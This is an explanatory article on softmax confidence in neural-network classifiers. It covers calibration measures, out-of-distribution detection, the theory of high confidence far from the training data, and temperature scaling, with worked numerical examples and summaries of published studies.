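# Softmax confidence: temperature scaling, the extra constant in the denominator, and null classes for out-of-distribution inputs

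## Softmax, confidence and calibration

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs, such as photographs, into a fixed list of classes, such as kinds of animal. Most neural-network classifiers end in a softmax layer, which turns the network's scores into probabilities that add up to 1. An input that belongs to none of the classes therefore still gets a full set of probabilities over those classes, and the largest may be close to 1. Researchers have tried two kinds of fix. The first rescales the scores so that the stated probability matches how often the classifier is right. The best-known method of this kind, temperature scaling, divides every score by a single fitted number. The second reserves some probability for "none of these", through an extra term in the softmax denominator or an extra trained output called the null class.

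### From scores to probabilities

For each input, the network computes one unnormalised score per class. The score of class k is its logit, z_k, and K is the number of classes. A logit can be any real number. The softmax exponentiates each logit and divides by the sum of the exponentials:

p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + … + exp(z_K))

Suppose the classes are cat, dog and horse, and a photograph gives the logits (4, 1, 0). The exponentials are 54.60, 2.72 and 1.00, and their sum is 58.32. Dividing each by the sum gives the probabilities (0.936, 0.047, 0.017). The prediction is "cat", with a confidence of 0.936. Confidence here means the largest probability the model gives to any known class. Because the exponential function grows quickly, cat's lead of 3 over dog in the logits becomes odds of about 20 to 1.

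### What cross-entropy training aims at

Training adjusts the network's weights to lower a loss averaged over labelled examples. The usual loss is the cross-entropy, which for one example is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the network gives the correct class. The loss is −ln 0.936, or 0.07, if the photograph shows a cat, and 3.07 if it shows a dog.

Cross-entropy is a proper scoring rule. *Classifier Calibration* (Silva Filho, Song and colleagues, 2021) defines this as a rule under which no prediction has a lower loss, averaged over the true distribution of labels, than the true probabilities. If a kind of photograph shows a cat 80% of the time and a dog otherwise, predicting 0.8 for "cat" gives an average loss of 0.8 × (−ln 0.8) + 0.2 × (−ln 0.2), which is 0.500. Predicting 0.9 gives 0.545, and predicting 0.7 gives 0.526. In general, if the true probabilities are q_k and the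 predicted ones are p_k, the expected loss exceeds its minimum by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum of q_k ln(q_k / p_k), which is zero only when the two sets of probabilities agree.

A network trained on this loss can still give misleading probabilities. The guarantee applies to a predictor that can output any probabilities and has reached the minimum on unlimited data, and real networks meet neither condition.

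Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023) show in *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* that a limited model can be miscalibrated even with unlimited data. They spread one class evenly over the numbers from −3 to 1 and the other evenly from −1 to 3. The correct probability is 0.5 where the classes overlap and 0 or 1 elsewhere. Logistic regression can produce only a smooth S-shaped curve, so it cannot match these steps, and the curve with the lowest cross-entropy gives probabilities that differ from the true frequencies. The model could also predict 0.5 everywhere, which would be perfectly calibrated but has a higher loss.

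Limited data cause a different problem, which Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) described for large image classifiers in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*. Once a network classifies almost all its training examples correctly, it can still lower the loss by becoming more confident. Doubling the logits (4, 1, 0) to (8, 2, 0) changes no prediction, but it raises the confidence from 0.936 to 0.997 and cuts the loss from 0.07 to 0.003 when the image is a cat. On new photographs, where some predictions are wrong, the same change makes the loss on those errors much larger. Guo and colleagues followed a 110-layer network during training on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. Late in training, its error rate on test images fell from 29% to 27%, but its probabilities got worse and its cross-entropy on those images rose.

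Overfitting probably does not fully explain poor calibration. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) points out that modern networks can overfit without losing accuracy on new data, and that in theoretical work on logistic regression, calibration does not simply worsen as parameters are added. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) found that several recent families of image classifier were more accurate and better calibrated than the networks of 2017.

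Błasiok and colleagues attribute this improvement to very large training sets, on which lowering the training loss amounts to lowering the loss on new data. Measurements by Minderer and colleagues give this explanation little support, because enlarging the pretraining set of one model family from 1.3 million to 300 million images had no consistent effect on calibration. However, every version then received its final training on the same 1.3 million images, so the comparison does not fully isolate the effect of training-set size. Minderer and colleagues suspect that the architecture explains the improvement. Whatever the cause, a network's size or accuracy is a poor guide to whether its confidence can be trusted.

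### Calibration and its measurement

A classifier is calibrated if its stated probabilities agree with observed frequencies. Of 100 predictions made with a confidence of 0.8, about 80 should be correct. In symbols, with Ŷ for the predicted class, Y for the true one and P̂ for the confidence:

P(Ŷ = Y | P̂ = p) = p, for every p between 0 and 1

The idea of calibration comes from weather forecasting. Silva Filho and colleagues reproduce a table of 123 rain forecasts from 1920, 15 of which gave a 40% to 49% chance of rain. It rained after 8 of those 15, or 53%, so the forecasts were somewhat low. A single forecast could not have shown this, because calibration is a property of groups of predictions.

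The definition above covers only the top class. A stricter version requires all K probabilities to match the frequencies. Silva Filho and colleagues warn that authors often overlook how much weaker the top-class version is. The difference can matter because a doctor, for example, may also want to rely on the probability of the second most likely diagnosis.

A reliability diagram shows how well a classifier is calibrated. It groups predictions into bins by confidence and plots the accuracy in each bin against the bin's average confidence. A calibrated classifier's points lie on the diagonal, and points below it indicate overconfidence.

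The expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number. It is the average gap between accuracy and confidence, with each bin weighted by its share of the predictions:

ECE = Σ_m (n_m / n) × |accuracy_m − confidence_m|

Here n_m is the number of predictions in bin m and n is the total. Silva Filho and colleagues work through an example with 30 predictions over three classes. They use five equal-width bins, and the lowest is empty.

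| Confidence bin | Predictions | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 7 | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.05 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 10 | 0.56 | 0.30 | 0.26 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 11 | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| 0.8 to 1.0 | 2 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.05 |

The ECE is (7 × 0.05 + 10 × 0.26 + 11 × 0.30 + 2 × 0.05) / 30, or about 0.21. Most of it comes from the two middle bins, where the classifier is badly overconfident.

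This number depends on the bins. If all 30 predictions go into a single bin, the average confidence is 0.62, the accuracy is 0.43 and the ECE falls to 0.18, because underconfident predictions now offset some of the overconfident ones. Wide bins can hide the error completely. For example, if a model makes 100 predictions at 0.9 and 100 at 0.7, and 80% of each group are correct, the ECE is 0.10 with a separate bin for each group but zero with a single bin.

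Very narrow bins can show a gap even when the classifier is perfectly calibrated, because a bin that holds one prediction has an accuracy of either 0 or 1. Harris, Bench and colleagues (2026) add in *Good Practice Guide for quantifying uncertainties for machine learning models* that predictions tend to fall in the top few of the usual equal-width bins, which then determine almost the whole result. Minderer and colleagues instead used 100 bins with equal numbers of predictions. ECE values from different papers are therefore hard to compare unless the papers used the same binning.

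A useless classifier can also have a perfect ECE. Suppose 60% of photographs show cats, 30% dogs and 10% horses, and a program outputs (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) for every photograph. Its confidence is always 0.6 and it is right 60% of the time, so its ECE is zero. *Diagnostic Uncertainty Calibration* (2020) describes such a predictor as perfectly calibrated but with no sharpness, meaning its probabilities do not distinguish one case from another.

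Cross-entropy does distinguish the constant predictor, whose average loss is 0.90, from a classifier that is confident and right, whose loss is nearly zero. It does so because the expected loss is the sum of two parts, one for poor calibration and one for failing to separate the classes. A low cross-entropy is therefore weak evidence of good calibration by itself, because a complex model can reach a low loss through high accuracy, as *All Models Are Miscalibrated, But Some Less So* (2025) notes. It is good practice to report both measures, along with accuracy.

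### Inputs unlike the training data

So far the new inputs have been in-distribution, meaning they come from the same source as the training data. An out-of-distribution (OOD) input comes from a different source, and in most experiments it belongs to none of the classifier's classes, such as a photograph of a car given to an animal classifier.

New data can differ from the training data in two ways, which *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats as independent. Under semantic shift, the data contains new classes, such as bicycles when the system has no class for them. Under covariate shift, the classes are familiar but look different, as when a system has to work at night. *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) formally defines covariate shift as a change in the distribution of inputs, P(x), while the probability of each label given the input, P(y | x), stays fixed.

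Papers disagree on whether covariate shift makes an input OOD. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark of about 40 detection methods, counts such inputs as in-distribution because their class is unchanged, so a detector should accept a blurry photo of a dog if dogs are a known class. *DisCoPatch* (2025) makes corrupted images of known classes one of its OOD detection tasks, so a detector should flag the same photo. The sections below treat covariate shift separately and, unless they state otherwise, use "OOD" only for inputs of unknown classes.

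OOD inputs also differ in how far they lie from the training data. *COOkeD* (2025) defines near-OOD inputs as those that belong to new classes but otherwise look much like the known ones, and far-OOD inputs as those that also differ in general appearance. For a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, whose ten classes include airplane, bird and truck, Zhang and colleagues use photographs of other objects as near-OOD and images of digits, textures and scenery as far-OOD. They could not separate the two groups by meaning for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, so they grouped the OOD datasets by how difficult they were for existing detectors. Near-OOD inputs are therefore harder to detect on ImageNet partly by definition.

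### Ranking known inputs above unknown ones

An OOD detector scores each input and accepts it as known if the score exceeds a threshold. The simplest score is the softmax confidence, which Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) proposed in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*.

The usual measure of a detector is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of in-distribution inputs accepted against the share of OOD inputs accepted as the threshold moves. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen in-distribution input scores higher than a randomly chosen OOD input. It is 50% for random guessing and 100% for perfect separation. For example, suppose five in-distribution inputs score 0.99, 0.95, 0.90, 0.80 and 0.60, and four OOD inputs score 0.85, 0.70, 0.50 and 0.40. The in-distribution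 input scores higher in 17 of the 20 pairs, so the AUROC is 85%.

AUROC averages over all thresholds, but a working system has to choose one. FPR95, the false positive rate at 95% true positive rate, is the share of OOD inputs that a detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of in-distribution inputs, so lower is better. *OpenOOD* (2022) uses this definition, which treats in-distribution inputs as the positive class. Zhang and colleagues treat OOD inputs as positive in the later version of the benchmark, so their FPR95 is the share of in-distribution inputs rejected when the detector catches 95% of OOD inputs. Swapping the classes leaves AUROC unchanged but can change FPR95 considerably.

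Zhang and colleagues tested softmax confidence as an out-of-distribution (OOD) detector on several datasets. On ImageNet, its AUROC was 76.0% for near-OOD images and 85.2% for far-OOD images. On CIFAR-100 the order was reversed, with 80.3% for near and 77.8% for far, so far-OOD images are not always easier to detect.

AUROC and FPR95 depend only on the order of the scores. If a classifier gave every known input a confidence of 0.99 and every unknown input 0.95, its AUROC would be 100%, although all its answers on the unknown inputs would be wrong. Hendrycks and Gimpel got a similar result when they trained a network on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and then gave it images of random noise. For Gaussian noise, the AUROC was 90%, yet the average confidence on the noise was 91%. For uniform noise, the AUROC was 99% and the average confidence was still 83%. A threshold tuned on examples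 of digits and noise could separate the two quite well, but the confidence on noise was far too high to be read as a probability of being right.

Good calibration does not guarantee good ranking either. The program that outputs (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) for every photograph has an ECE of zero on its own classes, but it gives known and unknown inputs the same confidence, so its AUROC for separating them is 50%.

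## Why probabilities that sum to one mislead on unfamiliar inputs

The softmax uses only the differences between logits. Adding the same number c to every logit multiplies every exponential by exp(c), and this factor cancels:

exp(z_k + c) / Σ_j exp(z_j + c) = exp(c) exp(z_k) / (exp(c) Σ_j exp(z_j)) = p_k

This property is known as shift invariance. Because of it, the probabilities carry no information about whether the logits were high or low overall.

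### A probability conditional on the known classes

The photograph in the previous section had the logits (4, 1, 0) for cat, dog and horse. Suppose a second photograph gives (−2, −5, −6), each 6 lower. The exponentials are now 0.1353, 0.0067 and 0.0025, which add up to 0.1446 instead of 58.32, but dividing by the sum still gives (0.936, 0.047, 0.017). The second photograph's low logits might be a sign that it shows none of the three animals, but its softmax output is identical to the first photograph's.

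Training does not set the overall level of the logits. The derivative of the cross-entropy with respect to z_k is p_k − 1 for the correct class and p_k for every other class. These derivatives sum to zero, so adding the same constant to every logit leaves the loss unchanged. A network may happen to produce low logits for unfamiliar images, but the loss does not train it to do so.

A softmax over K classes therefore estimates the probability of each class on the condition that the input belongs to one of the K. The unconditional probability has a second factor:

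p(cat) = p(cat | one of the known classes) × p(one of the known classes)

A softmax output of 0.936 for "cat" corresponds to a probability of 0.936 multiplied by the probability that the photograph shows a cat, a dog or a horse. The result is 0.927 if the photograph is 99% likely to show one of these animals, but 0.009 if it is only 1% likely. Making the probabilities of the known classes sum to one amounts to assuming that the photograph always shows one of them. Adding a constant to the denominator breaks the shift invariance and leaves some probability for other classes, as a later section explains.

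Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, show what can happen when a detector uses the conditional probability in place of the unconditional one. They trained LeNet-5, a small convolutional network, on only the automobiles and trucks of CIFAR-10 and tested it on photographs of dogs. The network confidently classified dogs as trucks, and its confidence on them was distributed almost exactly as on real trucks, so no confidence threshold could have separated the two. The features that distinguish trucks from cars evidently also matched something in the dogs, and the network had never needed to learn features that distinguish trucks from dogs.

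Low softmax confidence can mean that an input fits two known classes equally well or that it fits none of them, so a familiar input can also be mistaken for an unfamiliar one. Many ImageNet photographs contain objects from several known classes, and a classifier reasonably divides its probability among them. Li and colleagues found that confidence separated these photographs from images of unknown classes with an AUROC of only about 60%.

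### Confidence along a ray away from the data

Because of shift invariance, softmax can assign high confidence to an unfamiliar input. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that for ReLU networks, a common type, high confidence is almost unavoidable when the input is far enough from the training data.

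Their theorem covers networks that use the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. For a given input, each unit is either on or off. These on/off patterns divide the space of inputs into a finite number of regions with flat sides. Within each region, every logit is an affine function of the input, meaning a constant plus a weighted sum of the input values.

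Now take an input x and multiply it by a growing number α, so that it moves outward along a ray. Every region is convex, so it contains the whole line segment between any two of its points. A ray that has left a region can therefore never return to it. Since there are only finitely many regions, the ray must eventually enter one that it never leaves. From there on, each logit follows a straight line:

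z_k = s_k α + a_k

If class k has the largest slope, its probability is

p_k = 1 / (1 + Σ_{j≠k} exp(−(s_k − s_j) α + a_j − a_k))

Every exponential in the sum shrinks to zero as α grows, so the confidence tends to 1. For example, suppose the logits are 0.3α + 1 for cat, 0.2α + 2 for dog and 0.1α for horse. In the last column of the table, these logits are divided by a temperature of 10 before the softmax.

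| α | Logits (cat, dog, horse) | Confidence | Confidence at T = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4, 4, 1 | 0.488 | 0.365 |
| 50 | 16, 12, 5 | 0.982 | 0.499 |
| 100 | 31, 22, 10 | 1.000 | 0.654 |
| 1,000 | 301, 202, 100 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

At a higher temperature, the confidence still tends to 1, but it reaches a given level further out. Hein and colleagues note that rejecting low-confidence inputs does not help either, since these distant inputs have high confidence. High confidence does not require a large logit. With slopes of −0.1, −0.2 and −0.3, all three logits fall without limit and the confidence still tends to 1.

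The theorem has three conditions:

- The network must be piecewise affine. This holds for fully connected, convolutional and residual layers with ReLU or leaky ReLU units, average or max pooling, and a linear output layer.
- No two classes may have identical weights on the input within any region. Hein and colleagues find it hard to imagine that a normally trained network would violate this condition, unless its output were constant.
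- The result holds for almost every direction. The exceptions are directions in which two classes tie exactly for the largest slope.

A radial basis function network behaves differently. Each logit is a weighted sum of terms that decay with the squared distance between the input and a training example. Far from all the examples, every logit is close to zero, so each of the K classes gets a probability close to 1/K.

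Hein and colleagues measured how far away an input has to be by multiplying images of random noise by a growing factor until the confidence reached 99.9%. Over 10,000 trials, the median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on MNIST, 8.1 for CIFAR-10, 9.9 for CIFAR-100 and 28.1 for SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. They also trained networks to give uniform probabilities on noise images and on the most confidently classified variations of them. This raised the median factor for CIFAR-10 to 45.3 but left it at 9.9 for CIFAR-100. The theorem still applies to the retrained networks because their architecture is the same. A later section describes changing the architecture by adding a null logit designed to outgrow the others far from the data.

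Layer normalisation is an exception. It subtracts the mean from a layer's activations and divides them by their standard deviation, so the network is no longer piecewise affine. If it comes just before the output layer, as in many vision transformers, the length of the final feature vector is bounded however large the input is. The logits are therefore bounded too, and the confidence cannot get arbitrarily close to 1.

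Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, proved a related result for layer normalisation at any depth. If an infinitely wide, fully connected network is trained to convergence on squared error and has at least one layer normalisation, its expected output over random initialisations is bounded for every input, whereas without one, it grows without limit for some training sets. In their experiments with small ReLU networks, the standard network's outputs continued in a straight line beyond the training data, while those of the normalised networks levelled off.

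These results offer less protection than they may appear to. The proof does not cover cross-entropy training, and Ziomek and colleagues also show that no single bound holds for all the weights that minimise the training loss. More importantly, confidence can be very high even when the logits are bounded. With ten classes and logits between −5 and 5, it can reach 0.9996.

### Why confidence still detects many unknown inputs

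If these arguments were the whole story, softmax confidence would be useless for detecting unknown classes. In practice it works moderately well. Hendrycks and Gimpel tested it on images and text, with these results among others:

| Known classes | Unknown inputs | AUROC | Mean confidence on unknown inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Photographs of scenes | 95% | 72% |
| CIFAR-100 | Photographs of scenes | 91% | 56% |
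| MNIST digits | Characters in printed typefaces | 85% | 92% |
| 15 newsgroup topics | 5 other newsgroup topics | 75% | 65% |
| 40 Reuters news topics | 12 other Reuters topics | 95% | 47% |

As in the tests with noise, the confidence on unknown inputs was far too high. For CIFAR-100 it was 56%, while an even spread over the classes would give 1%. But the network was usually more confident on inputs from known classes.

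Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021), in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, explain this difference by looking at the last layer. Let h be the vector of features that enters the output layer and w_k the weight vector of class k. If the constant terms are negligible, the logit is

z_k = |w_k| |h| cos θ_k

where θ_k is the angle between h and w_k. The length of h acts like the inverse of a temperature, because halving it halves all the logits. The angle shows how closely the combination of features resembles the typical combination for class k.

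Training tends to spread the weight vectors evenly in different directions, with each class's examples in a tight cluster around its own vector. This leaves a large region between the clusters where confidence is low. Pearce and colleagues tested how much this arrangement matters by fixing the last-layer weights in advance and training the rest of a small network on three MNIST digits. Every version classified at least 99% of the digits correctly. When the weights were evenly spread or free to train, confidence separated the digits from pictures of clothing with an AUROC of about 99%. With three poor arrangements, the AUROC was only 70% to 74%.

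Unknown inputs must also land in the low-confidence region. Pearce and colleagues argue that they often do because a deep network acts as a filter. Its later layers respond to the features that distinguish the known classes, and an unrelated picture has few of these features or has unusual combinations of them. The picture's feature vector therefore tends to be shorter and to point between the class directions. To test this, they fed about 100 million random black-and-white patterns of 9 × 9 pixels to a network trained on digits of that size. The patterns with the highest confidence all had digit-like features.

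If the weight vectors have length 1 and are evenly spread, and h makes the same angle with every class except the best match, the confidence is approximately

1 / (1 + (K − 1) exp(−|h| (1/(K − 1) + cos θ)))

where θ is the angle to the best-matching class. For ten classes, a familiar input with |h| = 10 and cos θ = 0.9 gets a confidence of 0.9996. An unfamiliar one with |h| = 5 and cos θ = 0.5 gets 0.70. This is low enough to rank the second input below the first, although it still suggests that the prediction will probably be right.

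Softmax confidence does not always separate known inputs from unknown ones. Pearce and colleagues trained a ResNet-18, an 18-layer convolutional network, on each of five image datasets and used the other four as unknown inputs. The average AUROC was 88.4% when they scored inputs by the entropy of all the softmax probabilities, and 87.7% when they used only the largest probability. They then fitted a density to the features of the training images, so that an input counted as unknown if few training images had similar features, even if the softmax confidence was high. This raised the AUROC by 4.2 points over the entropy score, a gain they took to measure the errors caused by high confidence away from the training clusters and by ambiguous training images. They attributed the remaining 7.4 points, the gap to a perfect score, to known and unknown images that have nearly the same features.

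The split depends on how well the density was fitted, because any error in it counts as overlap. Li and colleagues tested overlap more directly by training a linear classifier on the features of both known and unknown images to tell them apart. Even with features from ViT-G/14, a very large vision transformer pretrained on internet-scale data, the classifier's AUROC was more than 5 points below 100% when the unknown classes were close to those of ImageNet. A non-linear classifier might do better, but a detector that has never seen the unknown classes would normally do worse. Overlap is a more serious problem than excess confidence because it limits any score computed from the same features.

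### Reversion to a constant prediction

*Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) found that predictions often become more cautious as inputs become less familiar. It compares these predictions with the optimal constant solution, the single prediction that would give the lowest training loss if the network had to ignore its input. For a classifier trained with cross-entropy, this is the frequency of each class in the training data, which is (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) in the earlier example with 60% cats, 30% dogs and 10% horses.

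The researchers trained networks on eight datasets of images and text and tested them on shifted versions, such as corrupted photographs and drawings of familiar objects. They measured each shift by how easily a simple classifier could tell the new data from the training data. The larger the shift, the closer the average prediction came to the constant solution. This happened with convolutional networks and transformers, and with three loss functions.

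The proposed mechanism resembles the filter that Pearce and colleagues describe. Each layer's weights respond mainly to a few directions in feature space, and the features of unfamiliar inputs lie more outside those directions. Their signal therefore shrinks from layer to layer until the biases, which do not depend on the input, determine most of the output. When Kang and colleagues set the features near the end of a network to zero, the output was close to the constant solution. The features behaved similarly in networks with batch normalisation, layer normalisation or neither.

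This evidence mostly concerns covariate shift, where the classes stay the same, so it only indirectly supports the argument about unknown classes. Some unfamiliar inputs also didn't have the expected effect. Adversarial images, which are altered slightly to cause errors, produced larger features than ordinary digits and moved predictions away from the constant solution. A network that estimated age from photographs of faces reverted to the constant solution when the photographs were blurred, but impulse noise made it predict higher ages. Kang and colleagues suggest that the network had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles.

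Reverting to a constant prediction on unfamiliar inputs helps only if that prediction is safe. A prediction that matches the class frequencies is less confident than a typical softmax output, but its probabilities still add up to 1 over the known classes. Kang and colleagues compared an ordinary classifier with a network trained to predict a reward of 1 for a correct label, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. With ten equally common classes, the average reward for any label is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5, so a network that reverts to the averages will abstain. The reward network abstained more often as the images became less familiar, while the ordinary classifier almost never abstained.

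### Unbounded rays and real images

The theorem and these experiments are compatible because they concern different ways of leaving the training data. Moving along a ray multiplies the input by a growing number without changing its direction. An unfamiliar photograph has a different pattern of pixels, but its pixel values stay within the same range as the training images. Hein and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem therefore does not apply directly to images. Kang and colleagues likewise restrict their theoretical analysis to inputs of limited size.

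The approximate formula above shows how both can be true of one network. The unfamiliar input with |h| = 5 and cos θ = 0.5 had a confidence of 0.70. In a ReLU network without biases, multiplying that input by 10 also multiplies h by 10 and leaves the angle unchanged, which raises the confidence to 1.000. Pearce and colleagues argue that such magnified inputs are natural outliers in a two-dimensional drawing of the input space but matter little for images, text and audio, whose values have fixed limits. The theorem is more relevant to measurements without such limits.

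Limiting pixel values to the valid range does not remove the problem. When Hein and colleagues brought their scaled noise images back into that range, at least 98.7% still had a confidence above 95%. They also searched near ordinary noise images for the variation with the highest confidence, changing each pixel by at most 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. Normally trained networks had an average confidence of 1.000 on the resulting images for all four datasets. Valid images with extreme confidence are thus easy to find by searching. On unaltered photographs from other datasets, the CIFAR-10 network had an average confidence between 74% and 80%, compared with 95% on its own test images.

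### Measurements on recent vision models

Larger models have reduced the error but not removed it. Li and colleagues tested 14 classifiers, treating the 1,000 ImageNet classes as known and three other sets of images as unknown. Softmax confidence had an average FPR95 of 66.5%, so it wrongly accepted about two thirds of the unknown images. On texture images, the rate was 66.2% for ResNet-50, a convolutional network with 50 layers, and 48.0% for the much larger ViT-G/14.

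*Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) and *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) probably reuse the ImageNet scores for softmax confidence that Zhang and colleagues reported in 2023, since the averages are the same.

Error rates from different papers may not be comparable. Li and colleagues report an FPR95 of 70.3% for ResNet-50 on nature photographs from the iNaturalist collection, while *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* reports 43.3%. The gap could come from different weights, different selections of photographs or the two opposite definitions of FPR95.

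*Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (2026) reports somewhat better results for an ImageNet classifier, with an average AUROC of 86.1% over five unknown datasets. The AUROC was 94.0% on iNaturalist but only 76.9% on SSB-hard, a set of classes chosen for their similarity to the known ones.

The same table shows that the overall level of the logits, which the softmax discards, can help detect unfamiliar inputs. Ranking images by their largest logit instead of their largest probability raised the AUROC from 94.0% to 97.2% on iNaturalist, but only from 76.9% to 77.6% on SSB-hard. Li and colleagues found that using the largest logit with ResNet-50 reduced the share of texture images wrongly accepted from 66.2% to 54.4%, but raised the share of images wrongly accepted from 77.4% to 80.4% on a set of unknown classes closer to those of ImageNet.

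## Temperature scaling: fitting one number after training

A classifier's confidence can be too high even on inputs from its known classes. Temperature scaling corrects this after training by dividing every logit by a single positive number, the temperature T, before the softmax:

p_k = exp(z_k / T) / (exp(z_1 / T) + … + exp(z_K / T))

At T = 2, the cat photograph's logits (4, 1, 0) become (2, 0.5, 0). Their exponentials are 7.39, 1.65 and 1.00, which sum to 10.04, so the probabilities are (0.736, 0.164, 0.100). The prediction is still "cat", but the confidence falls from 0.936 to 0.736. A temperature above 1 lowers the confidence, a temperature below 1 raises it, and T = 1 leaves it unchanged.

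### Choosing the temperature

Guo and colleagues, who made the method popular for neural networks, fit T in three steps:

1. Freeze the weights of the trained network.
2. Run the network on labelled examples held out from training and store the logits. These examples form the calibration set.
3. Choose the T that gives the lowest average cross-entropy on the stored logits and labels.

The calibration examples must be new to the network. Extreme confidence looks justified on training examples the network already classifies correctly, so fitting on them would make the temperature too low. The calibration examples should also resemble the inputs the classifier will receive in use. Later sections cover the effect of T on shifted or unfamiliar inputs and in combination with a null logit.

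Suppose a calibration set has 100 photographs, each with the logits 4, 1 and 0 in some order. The class with logit 4 is correct for 74 of them, the class with logit 1 for 16, and the class with logit 0 for 10.

| T | Confidence | Average cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.936 | 0.946 |
| 1.5 | 0.830 | 0.773 |
| 2 | 0.736 | 0.746 |
| 3 | 0.613 | 0.783 |

The loss is lowest at T = 1.98, where the confidence of 0.739 almost equals the accuracy of 74%. In a real calibration set, the logits vary between examples, so the fitted T is a compromise across them.

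Temperature scaling also works without the logits, by raising each probability to the power 1/T and dividing by the new total. For T = 2, the square roots of (0.936, 0.047, 0.017) are 0.968, 0.216 and 0.131, and dividing 0.968 by their sum gives 0.736 again.

Mattei and Loureiro trace the idea to the statistician D. R. Cox, who in 1958 used a fitted factor, 1/T, to test probability forecasts of yes-or-no events. A factor above 1 meant the forecasts varied too little, and a factor below 1 meant they varied too much. Medical researchers still use versions of this test.

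### Why the fit is easy, and when it fails

Let β = 1/T, the inverse temperature. The loss on one example whose correct class is y is then

−β z_y + ln(exp(β z_1) + … + exp(β z_K))

Mattei and Loureiro show that the average of this loss over the calibration set is a convex function of β, so every local minimum is a global minimum. The first term is linear in β. The second derivative of the other term is the variance of the logit of a class drawn at random with the tempered probabilities, and a variance is never negative. For the logits (4, 1, 0) at T = 2, this variance is 2.28.

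The loss is not convex in T itself. In the example above, the loss levels off towards ln 3 (about 1.10) as T grows. But each T corresponds to one β, so there is still only one minimum and a simple search will find it. Guo and colleagues needed about ten steps of a standard optimiser, which took a fraction of a second.

At the minimum the first derivative is zero, which gives a moment-matching condition:

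average of z_y = average of (p_1 z_1 + … + p_K z_K)

Both averages run over the calibration set. The left side is the average logit of the correct class, and the right side is what that average would be if the model's probabilities were true. In the example, the left side is 0.74 × 4 + 0.16 × 1 = 3.12. The right side is 3.79 at T = 1, which is too high, and 3.11 at T = 2.

Equivalently, at the best temperature the observed cross-entropy equals the average entropy of the predictions, which is the loss we would expect if the model's probabilities were correct. At T = 1, the observed loss is 0.946, but the average entropy is only 0.274. Because fitting the temperature only matches an average, the classifier can still be overconfident at some confidence levels and underconfident at others.

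Mattei and Loureiro also describe expectation consistency, an alternative that chooses the T at which average confidence equals accuracy. In earlier experiments, it was competitive with minimising cross-entropy, and better on some synthetic tasks.

The fit fails when the classifier makes no errors on the calibration set. Raising the confidence then lowers the loss on every example, so the best temperature is zero and every prediction gets a probability of 1. The calibration set is probably too small, though a probability of 1 would be right if the classifier never made mistakes. A classifier with an accuracy of 99% has a 37% chance of making no errors on 100 examples.

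One remedy is to require T ≥ 1, so the fit can never raise confidence. Another is to regularise the fit slightly, as *Structured Matrix Scaling for Multi-Class Calibration* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) does with Laplace smoothing, a standard way to keep estimated probabilities away from 0 and 1.

### What a temperature changes

Raising the temperature spreads the probability more evenly. The usual measure of this spread is the entropy, −Σ p_k ln p_k. For the logits (4, 1, 0), it rises from 0.27 at T = 1 to 0.75 at T = 2 and approaches 1.10 as T grows. Mattei and Loureiro prove that the derivative of the entropy with respect to β is −β times the variance of the logits. Raising T lowers β, so it increases the entropy unless all the logits are equal.

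The result also holds for most other measures of uncertainty, because raising the temperature never increases the sum of the m largest probabilities, for any m. Temperature scaling also reaches a given entropy with the smallest possible Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original distribution.

Qian, Liang and Adams (2025), in *Extending Temperature Scaling with Homogenizing Maps*, describe how raising T above 1 lowers every class probability above a certain cutoff and raises every one below it. The gap between two classes can still widen. In the cat example, dog's lead over horse grows from 0.03 to 0.06 because dog gains more than horse.

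These results apply to one input at a time. Averages over many inputs can behave differently, as Mattei and Loureiro point out. Suppose a classifier of cats and dogs gives "cat" a probability of 0.9999 on half of the photographs and 0.1 on the other half. The average probability of "cat" is 0.55. At T = 2, the two values become 0.99 and 0.25, and the average rises to 0.62. Each prediction is less certain, but the estimated proportions of cats and dogs are further from equal.

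### The only linear scaler that never changes the prediction

Dividing all logits by the same positive number keeps them in the same order, so temperature scaling never changes the predicted class or the accuracy. Mattei and Loureiro prove that no other linear method has this property.

A linear scaler replaces the vector of logits z with Wz + u, where W is a K × K matrix and u is a vector of K offsets. If this leaves the largest logit in the same position for every possible z, then W and u must have the form

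W = β I + 1αᵀ and u = γ1

Here I is the identity matrix, 1 is a vector of ones, α is any vector, β is a positive number and γ is any number. The terms with α and γ add the same amount to every logit. This shift doesn't change the softmax output, so the only remaining effect is multiplication by β, which is temperature scaling.

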